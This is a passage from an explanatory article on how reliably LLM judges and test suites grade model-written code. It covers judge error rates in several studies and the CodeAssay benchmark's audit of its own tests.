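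In a further experiment, the researchers made harmless changes to programs that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted, such as renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. When the researchers inserted a bug instead, it rejected at least 88% of the programs, but part of that success may come from its tendency to reject altered code.

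The judge's error rates also depended on who had written the code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which had passed the tests, but 28% of correct Java programs overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Difficulty may also explain some of the gap, because the human solutions covered every problem, including those too hard for the models.

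A judge might do better on a reference-only benchmark than these figures suggest. Crupi and colleagues didn't show the judges a reference solution, because a programmer reviewing new code wouldn't have one. An evaluator using CONCODE or CoNaLa could provide the reference, though the judge might then favour programs that resemble it.

Newer models are better judges. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and asked which was correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Choosing between two answers is easier than judging one program alone, because the judge can rely on exactly one being correct. Swapping the order of the answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points.

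As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 90% of the time on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only about 73% of the time on pairs it had written itself. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style and formatting influence the judges. But they could form a pair only from a problem that the model writing the code sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a stronger model's pairs probably came from harder problems. Whatever the cause, using one error rate for both models' code would make the comparison unfair.

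The wording of the prompt can change the error rates even more. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested models as judges on a correct and a faulty program for each problem in HumanEval, MBPP and a third benchmark. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and fix any faults. It accepted almost no faulty programs under either prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering only yes or no, rejected 26% of the correct programs on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. MBPP's one-sentence descriptions omit many details, so some of those rejections may have been reasonable.

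### CodeAssay, a benchmark with audited tests

Checking the grader before using it can greatly change a comparison. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. One researcher wrote the tasks, reference solutions and tests, and another looked for errors in the solutions, unstated requirements and wrong programs that would pass the tests.

Detailed records cover the first 138 tasks, and 87 of them had at least one defect. For 59 tasks, the auditor wrote an incorrect program that passed the tests. In 28, the tests required something the description didn't state, and in 7, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. The researchers dropped three tasks and repaired the rest.

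They then graded 1,890 programs, written by seven models under two prompts, with both the old and the repaired tests. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

The correction formula explains how this could happen. If the repaired tests are right, 166 of the programs were wrong and the old tests had passed half of them, so $f$ was 50%. The old tests had also rejected 5% of the correct programs, so $r$ was 5%. The two kinds of error affected almost the same number of programs and cancelled out in the average. But when the tests have the same error rates for two models, the gap between the models' scores is only $1-f-r$ times the true gap. Here that factor is 0.45, which would reduce a gap of 23.7 points to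 10.7, close to the 11.9 that the old tests gave.

Siddeeq and colleagues divide each task's tests into a public and a hidden set. A model sees the public tests and may revise its program once if the program fails any of them, but only the hidden tests count towards its score. The revision usually helped a little. On the hidden tests, GPT-4o-mini's revisions fixed four programs and broke three that had been right.

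The researchers also checked the repaired tests with mutation testing. The full test suites caught 82.6% of 4,008 altered copies of the reference solutions, and the hidden tests alone caught 74.8%. Some copies may behave exactly like the originals, so the true detection rates could be higher, but wrong programs can probably still pass.

With the ordinary prompt, scores ranged from 77.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 98.9% for both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Of the 21 pairs of models, 12 differed significantly under McNemar's test, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 solved every task that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved, plus 14 more. The two leading models failed only two tasks each, so the benchmark is too easy to rank the strongest models.

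Even with careful tests, a limit on output length almost led to a false finding. In an earlier version of the study, five of the models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which cut some answers short. Gemini scored 83.8% when the prompt asked for secure code, so that prompt seemed to make it less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for every model, Gemini scored 91.4% with the secure-code prompt, the same as with the ordinary one.
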